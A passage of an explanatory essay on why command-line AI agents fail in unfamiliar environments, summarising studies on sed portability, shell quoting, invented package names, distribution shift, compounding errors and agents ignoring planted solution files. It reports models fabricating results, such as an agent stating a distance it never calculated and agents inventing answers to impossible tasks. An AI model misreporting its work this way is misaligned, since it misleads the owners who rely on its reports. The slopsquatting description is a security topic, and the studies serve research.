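| `sed -i -e 's/8080/9090/' app.conf` | Edits the file | Edits the file and leaves a copy named `app.conf-e` |
| `sed -i.bak 's/8080/9090/' app.conf` | Edits the file and keeps `app.conf.bak` | Edits the file and keeps `app.conf.bak` |

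The errors do little harm, because the agent sees them and can try another form of the command. The third command is riskier on a Mac. It makes the right edit and returns an exit code of zero, but it also leaves a copy of the old settings. Some services load every file in their settings folder, so they could read the copy and go back to port 8080.

The agent can run `sed --version` to tell the versions apart. GNU `sed` prints its name and version, while macOS `sed` rejects the option. This is more reliable than checking the operating system, because people sometimes install GNU `sed` on a Mac. The agent can also skip the check by using the last form in the table, which works with both versions and keeps a backup.

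Claude Code's opening context names the platform, so the model has a good clue before it types anything. Codex's opening context gives only a weaker clue, the name of the shell. Zsh, for example, is the default on Macs, but some Linux users choose it too.

Models are not very good at spotting differences between operating systems unprompted. *An Empirical Analysis of Cross-OS Portability Issues in Python Projects* (2026) found that models had limited ability to judge whether pieces of Python code would work on Windows, Linux and macOS. In a second test, models had to repair code that was not portable, and a repair counted only if the program ran on all three systems and still did its job. They did much better when the prompt listed possible fixes for the symptom. Because the study tested Python programs, it is only indirect evidence about shell commands.

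### The same command through a second shell

Whether a command works can also depend on how it reaches the shell. To run a command on another machine, an agent might put it inside `ssh host "..."`. Two shells then interpret the quotation marks and dollar signs in the command, which can change their meaning.

*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol on 56 small tasks, such as writing an exact line of text full of awkward punctuation to a file. The model completed 94.6% of them when its commands ran directly, but only 30.4% when the same commands ran through a second shell. After the prompt gained one sentence about the extra shell, with no advice on quoting, the model wrote new commands that succeeded there in 91.1% of tasks. The new commands succeeded in only 55.4% of tasks when run directly, so telling the model about an extra shell that didn't exist would have been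 worse than telling it nothing.

The sentence greatly helped six of the eight model configurations and did not help the other two. The version numbers in *LibEvoBench* helped none of the models. A likely reason is that strong models already know the general rules of quoting and needed only to learn which case applied, while a version number is of little use to a model that has not learned separate rules for each version. If so, naming the platform should prevent most `sed` mistakes, since people have discussed that difference in public for years.

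Li and colleagues chose tasks that exposed quoting problems, so the percentages don't show how often agents meet these problems at work. The failures were often hard to notice because 23.4–47.0% of the failed commands, depending on the test condition, returned an exit code of zero, which normally signals success.

### Packages and options that do not exist

A model can also name something that has never existed. This matters most for packages, the bundles of software that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can register an unused name on these sites, so an attacker can publish harmful software under a name that models tend to invent and wait for somebody to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

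The standard early measurement of how often models name nonexistent software packages comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who gave programming questions to 16 models from 2023 and 2024. About half the questions came from the forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% of those named by open-source models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same questions to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers.

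Churilov checked each name against the live registries and counted it as invented only if no such package existed when the model gave its answer. Invented names made up between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions. The best commercial models of 2024 had done about as well, so the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, showed the clearest improvement, at 4.80%. Rates were lower for Stack Overflow questions (2.28–3.10% across all models) than for model-written ones (4.79–5.44%), which suggests that ordinary questions from programmers lead to fewer invented names.

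All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. Over about six months, somebody registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names. At least one of those packages contained malware, but others may have been harmless reservations. Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

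A failed download at least warns the agent that something is wrong, but the agent may get no warning if the wrong name belongs to a real package. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names that their detector flagged already existed on PyPI, as poor imitations of well-known projects. One flagged name was `pil`. Python code refers to the Pillow image library as `PIL`, so an agent that assumes the two names match might install the wrong package without seeing an error. Raj and Sahu relied partly on an automatic classifier, which may have flagged some legitimate packages. Still, because Churilov counted any registered name as real, his figures probably understate how often models name the wrong package.

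Neither study tested agents that search a registry before installing, and Churilov's five models did not include the strongest ones of late 2026. An agent can easily check whether a package exists, but it also needs to know whether the package is the right one. The project's own installation instructions are better evidence of that than a successful download.

Models also invent options. When Cipollone and colleagues asked models to list a function's arguments from memory, 7–42% of the arguments listed had never appeared in any version the researchers tracked, depending on the library and model. Some of these may have been valid, since certain functions accept arguments that they don't list. The test also required models to name every argument, while an agent typing a command needs only a few. Comparable figures are harder to find for shell commands, where a wrong option is often more dangerous,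 as it would be with `billctl`.

### Which of the four questions training can answer

Training is most useful for predicting what is on a machine. For instance, a model can predict that a Linux server probably uses GNU `sed`, and the agent can check this with a command. In-house programs are an exception, since training may give the agent no reason to look for them.

The agent cannot learn the server's current state from training, because the disk filled up long after training ended. Training can only help it choose which commands to run and interpret their output. If `df` shows that the disk is 97% full, the agent should rely on that output, regardless of what is typical of other servers.

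A model can only guess from its training what a machine is for, based on names and common setups. A note or a settings file may correct a wrong guess, but otherwise the agent has to ask.

Training also cannot determine what the agent is allowed to do. The company decides whether to delete last year's invoices, and the owner can put that decision in an instruction file or give it when asked. The agent would need this decision even if it knew every fact about the server.

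## Why performance falls when the environment changes

A `sed` command that edits a file on Linux but fails on a Mac is a small example of distribution shift. Researchers usually define shift for a predictor, a program that takes an input and gives an answer, and then extend the definition to agents.

### Shift for a predictor

Suppose a predictor reads a shell command and predicts whether it will succeed. Call the command x and the outcome y. The training examples come from a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each pairing of a command with an outcome. It splits into two parts:

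p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of commands and outcomes, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), differs between training and use. Either p(x), how often each command occurs, or p(y | x), the probability of each outcome given the command, may have changed.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. For example, a model that predicts whether a command will succeed might be trained mostly on programmers' commands, such as `git` and `python`, and then used on the billing server, where most commands manage databases and services. Each command succeeds or fails as before, but the model's training data included few like it. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. For example, in training data collected only on Linux machines, `sed -i 's/8080/9090/' app.conf` nearly always succeeds, but it fails on a Mac with the standard `sed`.

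A predictor that had learned the right answer for every input, however rare, would stay accurate under covariate shift but lose accuracy under concept shift, because some of the answers it learned would now be wrong.

Whether a change counts as concept shift or covariate shift depends on what the input includes. If x contains the platform as well as the command, the rule that this command fails on a Mac was always true, and the predictor only lacked examples from Macs, so the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. The `old_backup` case is similar. Nothing in the agent's opening context distinguishes this server from those where such a folder is safe to delete, but a note inside the folder would. Situational knowledge supplies the missing part of the input, though it helps only if the model has learned how to use it. The version numbers in *LibEvoBench* also supplied missing information,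 but they made no measurable difference.

### Shift for an agent

An agent gives many answers in a row, and each one can change the machine. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard description of this situation. The environment has a state, which for a server includes every file, running program and connection. The agent takes an action, such as a command. A transition function determines the next state from the current state and the action, and the agent receives an observation, such as the command's output. The description also includes the user's instruction and a reward for completing the task.

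The agent never sees the whole state. It chooses from its history, which at step t is

h = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where q is the instruction, each a is an action and each o is an observation. The agent's policy, π(a | h), gives the probability of each possible next action after that history. Training sets the policy, and the environment determines which histories it has to deal with.

| What changes | Part of the description | Example on the billing server |
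|---|---|---|
| The task | Instructions | The agent trained on repairing code, and the user wants disk space |
| The tools | Available actions | `billctl` is present and a familiar program is missing |
| A command's effect | Transition function | Somebody replaced `rm` with a script that moves files to a trash folder on the same disk |
| The output format | Observations | `df` counts in blocks of 512 bytes, where the agent expects 1,024 |

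A missing program is the easiest of these changes to notice because the shell prints an error. The replacement `rm` prints nothing, just as the real one does, but the disk stays full. The unfamiliar `df` doesn't change the machine, but it adds a misleading number to the agent's history. An agent that misreads the blocks will believe the server has twice as much free space as it does, and will base every later decision on that error.

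Xi and colleagues assume a deterministic transition function, which means the same action in the same state always has the same result. This assumption is reasonable for the simulators they tested but not for a shared server, which other people and programs keep changing.

### How errors compound

An agent's mistake changes its next input, unlike a predictor's. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses the consequences for programs that learn to act by copying an expert.

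Suppose an agent learns from records of a careful administrator's work and, in the situations she encountered, picks a different action from hers with probability ε at each step. Its first error may put the machine in a state that she would never have caused. The records have no examples of what to do there, so the agent's error rate may be much higher than ε, and its next error may take the machine even further from the situations in the records.

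Let each wrong step cost at most 1, and let a run have T steps. If errors do not compound, the agent's expected extra cost compared with the expert is about Tε. Ross and Bagnell's bound shows that if errors do compound, the extra cost can grow as T²ε. For a run of 27 steps with an error rate of 1%:

- without compounding, Tε = 27 × 0.01 = 0.27;
- with compounding, T²ε = 27² × 0.01 = 7.29.

Doubling the run to 54 steps doubles the first figure to 0.54 and quadruples the second to 29.16.

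*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains where the square comes from. The probability that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the learner never recovers, it gets all T − t + 1 steps from t onward wrong. Multiplying the two and adding up over 27 steps gives an expected total of about 3.5 wrong steps. This is about half the upper bound of 7.29, but still 13 times the total expected without compounding. About 76% of such runs contain no error, while the other 24% average nearly 15 wrong steps each.

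The bound assumes an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation. It also allows for the worst case, in which the learner never gets back on track. *Toward the Fundamental Limits* proves that this case can't be ruled out in general, because in some specially constructed environments errors compound for any learner, even one that can question the expert during training.

Mistakes are easier to recover from in most real environments. If the agent notices each error and returns to a familiar state within three steps, it loses about three steps per error instead of the rest of the run, and the expected total loss is about 3 × 0.27 = 0.81 steps. The Mac's `sed` allows this recovery because it prints an error and leaves the file unchanged, but deleting `old_backup` does not. The damage from an error at a terminal therefore varies enormously, and an average error rate is a poor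 guide to how a run will end. An agent that upgrades the wrong library at step 4 could in principle undo it at step 5, but only if it suspects the upgrade.

Language models also differ from the learner that the bound describes. Their training data includes a lot of text about mistakes and repairs, and developers often train them further by reinforcement learning, in which they act for themselves and so practice in the states that their own errors produce. Ross and Bagnell's alternatives to plain copying also train the learner over several episodes of interaction.

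### The OpenAgent study

If practising on its own errors helps an agent, then an agent trained by reinforcement learning should handle a changed environment better than one trained by copying. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a setting they call OpenAgent. They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce records of successful runs, which is close to the kind of copying Ross and Bagnell analysed. In reinforcement learning, it attempted each task several times and was rewarded mostly for correct answers and to a lesser extent for using the right format.

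The agent answered questions about places in Beijing by calling tools, not by working in a shell. It had 12 tools, such as one that finds a telephone number from a pair of coordinates, and a question could take up to six steps. Lv and colleagues replaced the names and telephone numbers with random strings so that the model couldn't answer from memory. They used 6,050 examples for training and 880 for testing, and the two sets covered different places.

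They then changed the environment in four ways:

- Query shift changes how users word their requests.
- Action shift changes the tools' names, functions or order of use. It covers both new tools and familiar tools with new effects.
- Observation shift changes what the tools return, for example to an error or an empty result.
- Domain shift changes all of these together but keeps the underlying structure of the problems.

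The tests fall into four tiers. Perception covers understanding the request and the tool descriptions, and interaction covers responding to what the tools return. Reasoning covers following changed rules and planning a different way to reach the answer. Internalization covers applying a learned method in a new domain and recognising that a task is impossible.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of training. Where Lv and colleagues changed several tools one at a time, the figure is an average over those tools.

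| Tier | Change | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Perception | Request reworded or made vaguer | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Perception | Request buried in irrelevant text | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Perception | Tool's name replaced by a random code | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Perception | Familiar name, different function | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Interaction | Results in a different format | 82.2 | 90.5 |
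| Interaction | Tool returns an error | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Interaction | Tool returns nothing | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Interaction | Error message names a replacement tool | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Reasoning | Tool calculates by a new rule | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Reasoning | Tools depend on each other in reverse order | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Internalization | Medical registration instead of places | 59.2 | 87.8 |

On most of the tests, agents trained by reinforcement learning lost much less performance than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. When a tool failed and the error message named a replacement, the first group lost about two points and the second lost 25. In one example, a distance tool returned a message that its `mode` setting had to be 3 from now on. The agent trained by reinforcement learning called the tool again with the new setting. The fine-tuned agent invented an explanation for the message and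 looked up the owner of a telephone number, which had nothing to do with the question.

Lv and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model had learned to continue with its plan whatever it observed. Every observation in its training data confirmed that the previous action had worked, so the data contained no examples where an observation required a change of plan. This explanation is plausible and fits the theory well, but the experiment did not isolate the cause, because the two methods also differed in other ways, including their accuracy before the environment changed.

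Reinforcement learning was clearly worse in one respect: irrelevant text around the request lowered its performance by 30 points, compared with seven for supervised fine-tuning. An agent on the billing server would often face such text, because people at work add background, apologies and half-remembered history to their requests.

Neither method handled the reversed order. The documentation stated the new order, yet both models often kept following the old one. A terminal agent could make the same mistake by stopping a service before backing it up, as is usual, when the company's backup program needs the service running.

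Both models also often failed to give up when a task became impossible. When a necessary tool failed permanently and had no substitute, the untrained model refused to answer 12.2% of the time and the fine-tuned model 0.2%. In one such case, the fine-tuned model reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres that it had never calculated. The model trained by reinforcement learning usually acknowledged the failure but often made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues attribute this to a reward designed on the assumption that every problem has a solution. An agent that did the same might tell the billing server's owner that it had freed space when it hadn't.

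Training was still worthwhile. The untrained model answered only 29% of the unchanged questions, and both trained models beat it under every change in the table. But training did change how reliably a model's score in the training environment predicted its score elsewhere.

These results come from one small 2024 model doing one family of look-up tasks, and the strongest agents of late 2026 are far more capable. To check that their simulated tools were not the cause, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service, retrained both models and found the same patterns.

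### Training on disturbed examples

Lv and colleagues' remedy, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, keeps supervised fine-tuning but disturbs 30% of the examples. Some of these contain an unexpected response mid-run, followed by the action that recovers from it. Others end in a fatal error and a refusal to answer. The rest have renamed tools and reworded tool descriptions.

They tested the remedy on one hard change from each tier. The first three columns below show the change in accuracy, in per cent, from the unchanged environment, and the last shows how often the model refused an impossible task.

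| Training data | Familiar name, different function | Replacement tool named | Reversed order | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| All three disturbances | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |
| Unexpected responses only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Renamed tools only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |

The exact size of the recovery is uncertain. In Lv and colleagues' detailed results, the loss without the remedy was 21–41% for the replacement tool, depending on which tool failed, and 52% for the reversed order. Neither agrees with the first row. Still, the remedy clearly recovered most of the lost accuracy on the first change, where the two sets of results agree. The model also went from almost never refusing to almost always refusing when it should. Its accuracy on the other tests didn't collapse,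 so it wasn't simply refusing everything.

Training on each disturbance mostly improved the matching skill. Examples of fatal errors improved refusal and little else, while unexpected responses improved recovery but not refusal. Lv and colleagues say they generated the disturbances without knowledge of the test's variations, but their example of an unexpected response, a message naming another tool, is also one of the tests. The results therefore show that a model can learn to handle kinds of change its developers thought of. They are much weaker evidence about changes nobody anticipated, such as `old_backup`.

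### Training in one environment and working in another

Lv and colleagues changed one environment one part at a time. Other researchers have moved agents between environments that have little in common, which is closer to what happens when an agent is trained in containers and then deployed on a company's server.

Xi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights in one of five simulated environments, then tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop, an online shop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, where it makes items from the game Minecraft; ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text; and BabyAI, a simple grid world.

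In the environment where they trained, the small models gained about 51 points on average and the large ones about 41. In the other four environments, the small models gained an average of 3.32 points and the large ones 3.44. Learning transferred far better between tasks within a single environment. Training the larger model on only the easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

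Results varied widely between pairs of environments, which the averages don't show. Training the 7-billion model on SearchQA raised its WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07. Both environments involve searching, and the trained agent had learned to search for the key details, whereas the original model tended to paste the whole instruction into the search box. Training the same model on BabyAI cut its WebShop score to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded from the runs that the agent had come to depend on the list. A shell provides no such list, so an agent that had come to depend on one might do badly there.

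In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training a model in one environment lowered its performance in others. They began with a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could already do some tasks in each of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. For each environment, they trained this model further there and tested it in the other three. Its success rate fell in all 12 combinations. After training on ALFWorld, for example, it dropped from 38.3% to 30.5% on WebShop and from 18.0% to 10.0% on SciWorld.

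The two studies' results conflict for one pair of environments. In Xi and colleagues' tests, training the larger model on ALFWorld raised its WebShop score by about six points. They used a different model and scoring method, and either difference could explain the conflict. Training in one environment seems to give a small and unreliable benefit in unfamiliar ones, so nobody should assume that benefit without a test.

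Liu and colleagues found that the less damaging training environments gave the agent more text to read at each step and needed longer plans. They call this evidence indicative because the study covered only four environments. Realism did not determine which environments transferred well. Sokoban is an abstract puzzle, yet training on it preserved more of the model's skill in the simulated laboratory (13.0%) than training on realistic household tasks did (10.0%).

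One experiment tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw in half of its training runs. For example, an agent doing a household task might also be told that the wall is blue, or that a monitor is showing a shopping page. After training on WebShop with these additions, the model's success rate on ALFWorld was 25.8%, compared with 17.0% without them, and it also improved on the other two test environments. The benefit was much smaller when the training environment was ALFWorld or Sokoban. This suggests that training containers could be improved simply by adding files unrelated to the task.

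Covering more environments in training helps, at least in the environments covered. Liu and colleagues gave their model supervised training on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld before the reinforcement learning. When they later trained it elsewhere, it lost much less performance on those environments than a version that skipped the supervised stage. After training on Sokoban, its WebShop success rate fell by 11% of its starting value, compared with 56% for the other version. But its performance on Sokoban, which the examples didn't include, became more fragile. Training on WebShop cut its Sokoban success rate by 36%, while the version without supervised training improved slightly on Sokoban.

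Xi and colleagues trained agents on all five of their environments, either together or one after another, and obtained good results in each with little forgetting. However, they tested these agents only on the same five environments, so the results don't show how the agents would do in a sixth. When they trained on two environments and tested on the other three, adding the second environment sometimes raised scores and sometimes lowered them. An agent trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, and adding BabyAI lowered that to 23.0. The order of training also mattered. On TextCraft, an agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.63 points higher than one trained on the same two in reverse order.

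Agents seem to transfer better when the new environment resembles the old one. *ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2026) trained models on some of the applications in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and tested them on tasks that needed other applications. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-9B completed 70.83% of the tasks with familiar tools and 61.15% of those with unfamiliar ones. For the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the gap was 1.5 points. The agents received descriptions of the unfamiliar tools, which often did much the same job as familiar ones, such as searching for songs instead of products.

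Even these gaps are hard to interpret, because the two sets of tasks may not be equally difficult. On a second benchmark, FTRL, the same 9-billion-parameter model scored 38.70 with familiar tools and 61.20 with unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to have helped the model, so those tasks were probably easier, although there were only 32 of them.

Terminal agents may cope better with a new environment than agents that play household games. According to the survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), skills transfer well between mathematics, code and science, which models have read a lot about before any agent training, but hardly at all to abstract logic. Models have also read a lot about shell commands by then, so an agent trained in one set of Linux containers could do well on another company's Linux server, as long as the job depends on features that Linux servers share.

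## What agents discover on a machine and fail to use

An agent can make up for some gaps in its training by exploring the machine. Exploration helps only if the agent finds a fact, recognises that it matters to the task, and changes its plan accordingly.

Suppose a folder called `old_backup` contains a note named `ONLY_COPY.txt`. One agent may delete the folder without looking inside, and another may read the note and delete the folder anyway. A third may list the folder's contents while comparing folder sizes, so that the note's name enters its context but its reasoning never mentions it. An instruction to look around would help only the first agent.

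### Planting the solution

Engländer and colleagues measured the first step separately from the other two by planting a complete solution where the agent was likely to see it. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, they put a script called `solution.sh` in the folder where the agent starts. In AppWorld, where the agent operates simulated apps through a program called `cli`, they added a command, `cli solution`. The help text shown by `cli --help` included the command and said that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

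They counted a discovery when the agent's commands brought the file or the description into its context, and an interaction when the agent ran a command that named the solution, for example to read or execute it. The second measure is a little rough. It would miss an agent that read the script by printing every file with `cat *`, and it would include one that deleted the script unread.

Each agent attempted each task n = 10 times. If c of those attempts included an interaction, the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the ten include at least one is

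1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The reported figure, interaction@k, is the average of this over all tasks, and discovery@k works the same way. For a task with three interactions in ten attempts:

- for k = 1, the result is 1 − 7/10 = 30%;
- for k = 5, it is 1 − 21/252 = 91.7%;
- for k = 10, it is 100%, since all ten attempts must include the three.

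The table gives the k = 1 figures, which are the percentages of runs. The version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning in the table had extra training on terminal tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Saw the solution | Opened or used it | Pass rate without it | Pass rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 62.0 |
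| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7 | 50.3 | 28.0 | 45.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 63.1 | 63.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Command A | 93.9 | 14.8 | – | 42.2 |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 43.1 |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100 | 0.3 | 63.3 | 62.3 |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8 | 6.3 | 34.7 | 34.5 |

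Agents in AppWorld nearly always saw the solution because their instructions told them to run `cli --help` first. They almost never used the solution, and their pass rates barely changed.

On Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and Command A used the solution in about 63% of the runs where they saw it, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 46%. These figures are the interaction rate divided by the discovery rate. Engländer and colleagues' conclusion that agents ignore discovered solutions in most trials, even under the best settings they found, is therefore too strong for Terminal-Bench.

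The same model, given the same task and solution file, also opened the file in some runs but not others. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.1% of single runs, but on 82.5% of the tasks it used the solution in at least one of ten runs.

### Which step failed

Engländer and colleagues took the runs in which gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 saw the solution but ignored it, and had a model classify them using the agent's reasoning and actions in the three turns after each sighting. In 97–98% of these runs on SWE-bench Verified, the agent's reasoning never mentioned the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning never mentioned the solution in 50% of these runs, and in another 45% it mentioned the solution without planning to look at it.

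A run counted as acknowledging the solution even if the agent only listed the command's name. In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b had to send a phone message to certain friends and roommates. It copied out the names of the available apps, with `solution` between `simple_note` and `splitwise`, and went straight on to the help text for `phone`. The agent had hardly recognised that the command mattered. Runs where the agent planned to use the solution and then didn't were rare, at 3.1% or less.

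The third step can fail too. In another experiment, Engländer and colleagues removed the file from Terminal-Bench and wrote the full solution into gpt-oss-120b's first piece of reasoning, as though the model had thought of it. The pass rate was 61.7%, compared with 44.5% on the ordinary benchmark and 76.3% when the same content was in the user's request. The agent had the solution whether it appeared in its own reasoning or in the request, but used it better when it came from the user.

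Even when the user told agents to find `solution.sh` and run it, they interacted with the file in 95% of runs and passed in 81.7%. Some of the planted scripts may not have worked reliably, which would make agents' performance on the third step look worse than it is.

Agents paid less attention to clues that took more work to use. Interaction stayed at 37–38% when the solution was in a commented `README.md`, or split between two files with a note that something was missing. It fell to about 20% when the solution was encrypted and a second file explained how to decrypt it. The pass rate in that version was 37.9%, lower than with no planted solution, perhaps because some agents spent their effort on the decryption. Clues on a real machine are usually more like the split files than `solution.sh`, since one settings file often refers to something explained elsewhere.

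### Whether the agents were avoiding a cheat

An agent might leave `solution.sh` alone because opening it looks like cheating. That would be good behaviour for a file that appears to be an answer key, but we would then learn little from the experiment about how agents treat an honest note from a machine's owner.

Engländer and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. The sorting model's categories included "suspects a trap", which it never chose, and "prefers its own approach", which it chose for at most 4.9% of the runs, but there was no category for cheating. The model also had access only to what the agent wrote down, so an agent that avoided the file without giving a reason would have looked as if it hadn't noticed it. The agent's instructions on all three benchmarks were to complete the task "all by yourself". This meant not asking the user for help, but a model might interpret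 it more broadly.

Other results make it unlikely that reluctance to cheat is the main reason agents skip the planted file, at least on Terminal-Bench. When the file was called `README.md`, which doesn't suggest cheating, gpt-oss-120b opened it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as when it was called `solution.sh`. The benchmark's standard prompt also told the agent to investigate every file it found before starting the task, so an agent that skipped the file was disobeying an instruction and probably wasn't doing so out of concern for the rules.

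The effect of a reminder supports the same conclusion. When the agent first saw `solution.sh`, it received a reminder to consider whether anything it had observed could be relevant, and the rate of interaction with the file rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. The reminder gave no permission to use an answer key, so it should not have changed the behavior of an agent that was avoiding the file because it objected to cheating.

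The cause of the gap is still unclear in AppWorld, where it was widest. The command was called `solution` in every version of the test, so the figures of 0.3–6.3% may reflect some reluctance to use it as well as inattention. The Terminal-Bench results are therefore the better guide to how agents treat ordinary files.

### Tools, reasoning and prompts

Giving the agent a special file-editing tool made it less likely to use the solution. Engländer and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds, Terminus and SWE-agent.

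| Model and scaffold | Interaction, shell only | Interaction, shell and editor | Pass rate, shell only | Pass rate, shell and editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 17.4 | 11.3 | 46.9 | 50.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 16.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 | 48.6 |
| Command A, Terminus | 21.5 | 19.0 | 42.7 | 44.6 |
| Command A, SWE-agent | 11.1 | 5.4 | 25.2 | 35.2 |

Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editor starts editing straight away, while one with only a shell has to look at files first. Agents that used the solution first did so at about the same point in both conditions, at a median of step 18 with the editor and step 15 without it, so the editor seems to have prevented use of the solution in some runs rather than delayed it. This version of Command A was not fine-tuned with the editor, so the habit of editing straight away probably came from earlier training.

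The editor also raised every pass rate, in one case enormously, so for tools the goals of curiosity and performance conflicted. The paper's claim that the settings which produce the most curiosity also produce the best performance is true of the prompts it tested, but not of the tools. A developer choosing by benchmark score would include the editor.

On Terminal-Bench, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning from low to medium to high increased interaction from 11.1% to 27.9% to 37.1%. Part of the increase came from the agent seeing the solution more often, but among runs where it saw the solution, the share that used it also rose, from 18% to 46%. On SWE-bench Verified, interaction rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. In AppWorld, it stayed near zero at every setting.

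Prompts had a smaller effect. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23.1% of Terminal-Bench runs. Adding an instruction to explore first raised this to 29.3%, and also telling the agent to be curious raised it only to 30.1%. The instruction to investigate every file raised it most, to 37.1%. It also gave the best pass rate on the ordinary benchmark, 44.5% versus 40.0% for the basic prompt, though the smaller differences between prompts could be due to chance.

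Asking a model to review what it has seen has helped in other settings. *Exploring exploration with foundation agents in interactive environments* tested whether models could work out hidden rules over many trials. Most improved with practice only when prompts made them summarise their observations at regular intervals. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, however, an instruction to reflect after every command raised interaction only to 30.6%. The well-timed reminder did much better, but the experimenters could send it only because they knew which file mattered. On the billing server, someone would already have to know about `old_backup` to send such a reminder.

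The benefit from extra reasoning suggests that stronger models than these three may notice more. But in the one comparison between successive versions of a model, from GLM-4.5 to GLM-4.7, interaction rose from 35.2% to 49.9% on Terminal-Bench and fell from 2.5% to 0.3% in AppWorld.

### What fine-tuning changed

Narrow training might teach an agent to stop exploring its environment. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Command A on either varied terminal tasks, AppWorld tasks or code repairs. For each training task, gpt-oss-120b made five attempts, and the researchers kept only the shortest successful one. That selection could itself discourage exploration, because reading an unrelated file makes a run longer.

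AppWorld is the narrowest of the three. Only four of Terminal-Bench's 80 tasks involve the same kind of work, so comparing the first two models shows roughly what narrow training does.

| Tested on | Fine-tuned on | Saw the solution | Used it | Used it at least once in ten runs | Pass rate | Passed at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Terminal tasks | 90.8 | 6.3 | 41.5 | 34.5 | 69.0 |
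| AppWorld | AppWorld | 98.4 | 3.7 | 26.9 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | Terminal tasks | 79.7 | 50.3 | 92.9 | 45.1 | 83.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | AppWorld | 65.6 | 40.8 | 81.7 | 44.6 | 80.0 |

In AppWorld, the model trained there saw the solution more often but used it less. It passed more often on a single attempt, but the model with broader training solved slightly more tasks when given ten attempts. Engländer and colleagues take this as a sign that narrow training makes an agent try the same approach repeatedly. They trained each model three times, and the interaction rates in AppWorld did not overlap (3.0–4.9% for the models trained there and 6.1–6.5% for those with broader training). The ten-attempt pass rates did overlap, so that result is less certain.

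A different step failed on Terminal-Bench, although the effect looks the same in the table. The model trained on AppWorld saw the solution much less often, but when it did, it used the solution about 62% of the time, compared with 63% for the other model. Narrow training seems to have made this agent look around less on unfamiliar tasks, without making it worse at using what it found.

Training on the same kind of task as the benchmark helped somewhat. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained on code repairs used the solution in 21.5% of runs, compared with 14.8% for the model trained on terminal tasks. This comparison is based on a single training run of the code-repair model.

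Engländer and colleagues also tried to train the missing behaviour directly. They selected training runs that began with curious first turns, removed files partway through a run and put them back, and inserted bad turns from which the agent had to recover. None of these methods increased interaction with the planted solutions. Lv and colleagues had more success training on disturbed examples, but their agents had to react to an error or a changed tool that blocked the plan. A planted solution does not block the plan, so an agent can ignore it and carry on, as it could with a note in `old_backup`.

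### Installed tools that an agent never runs

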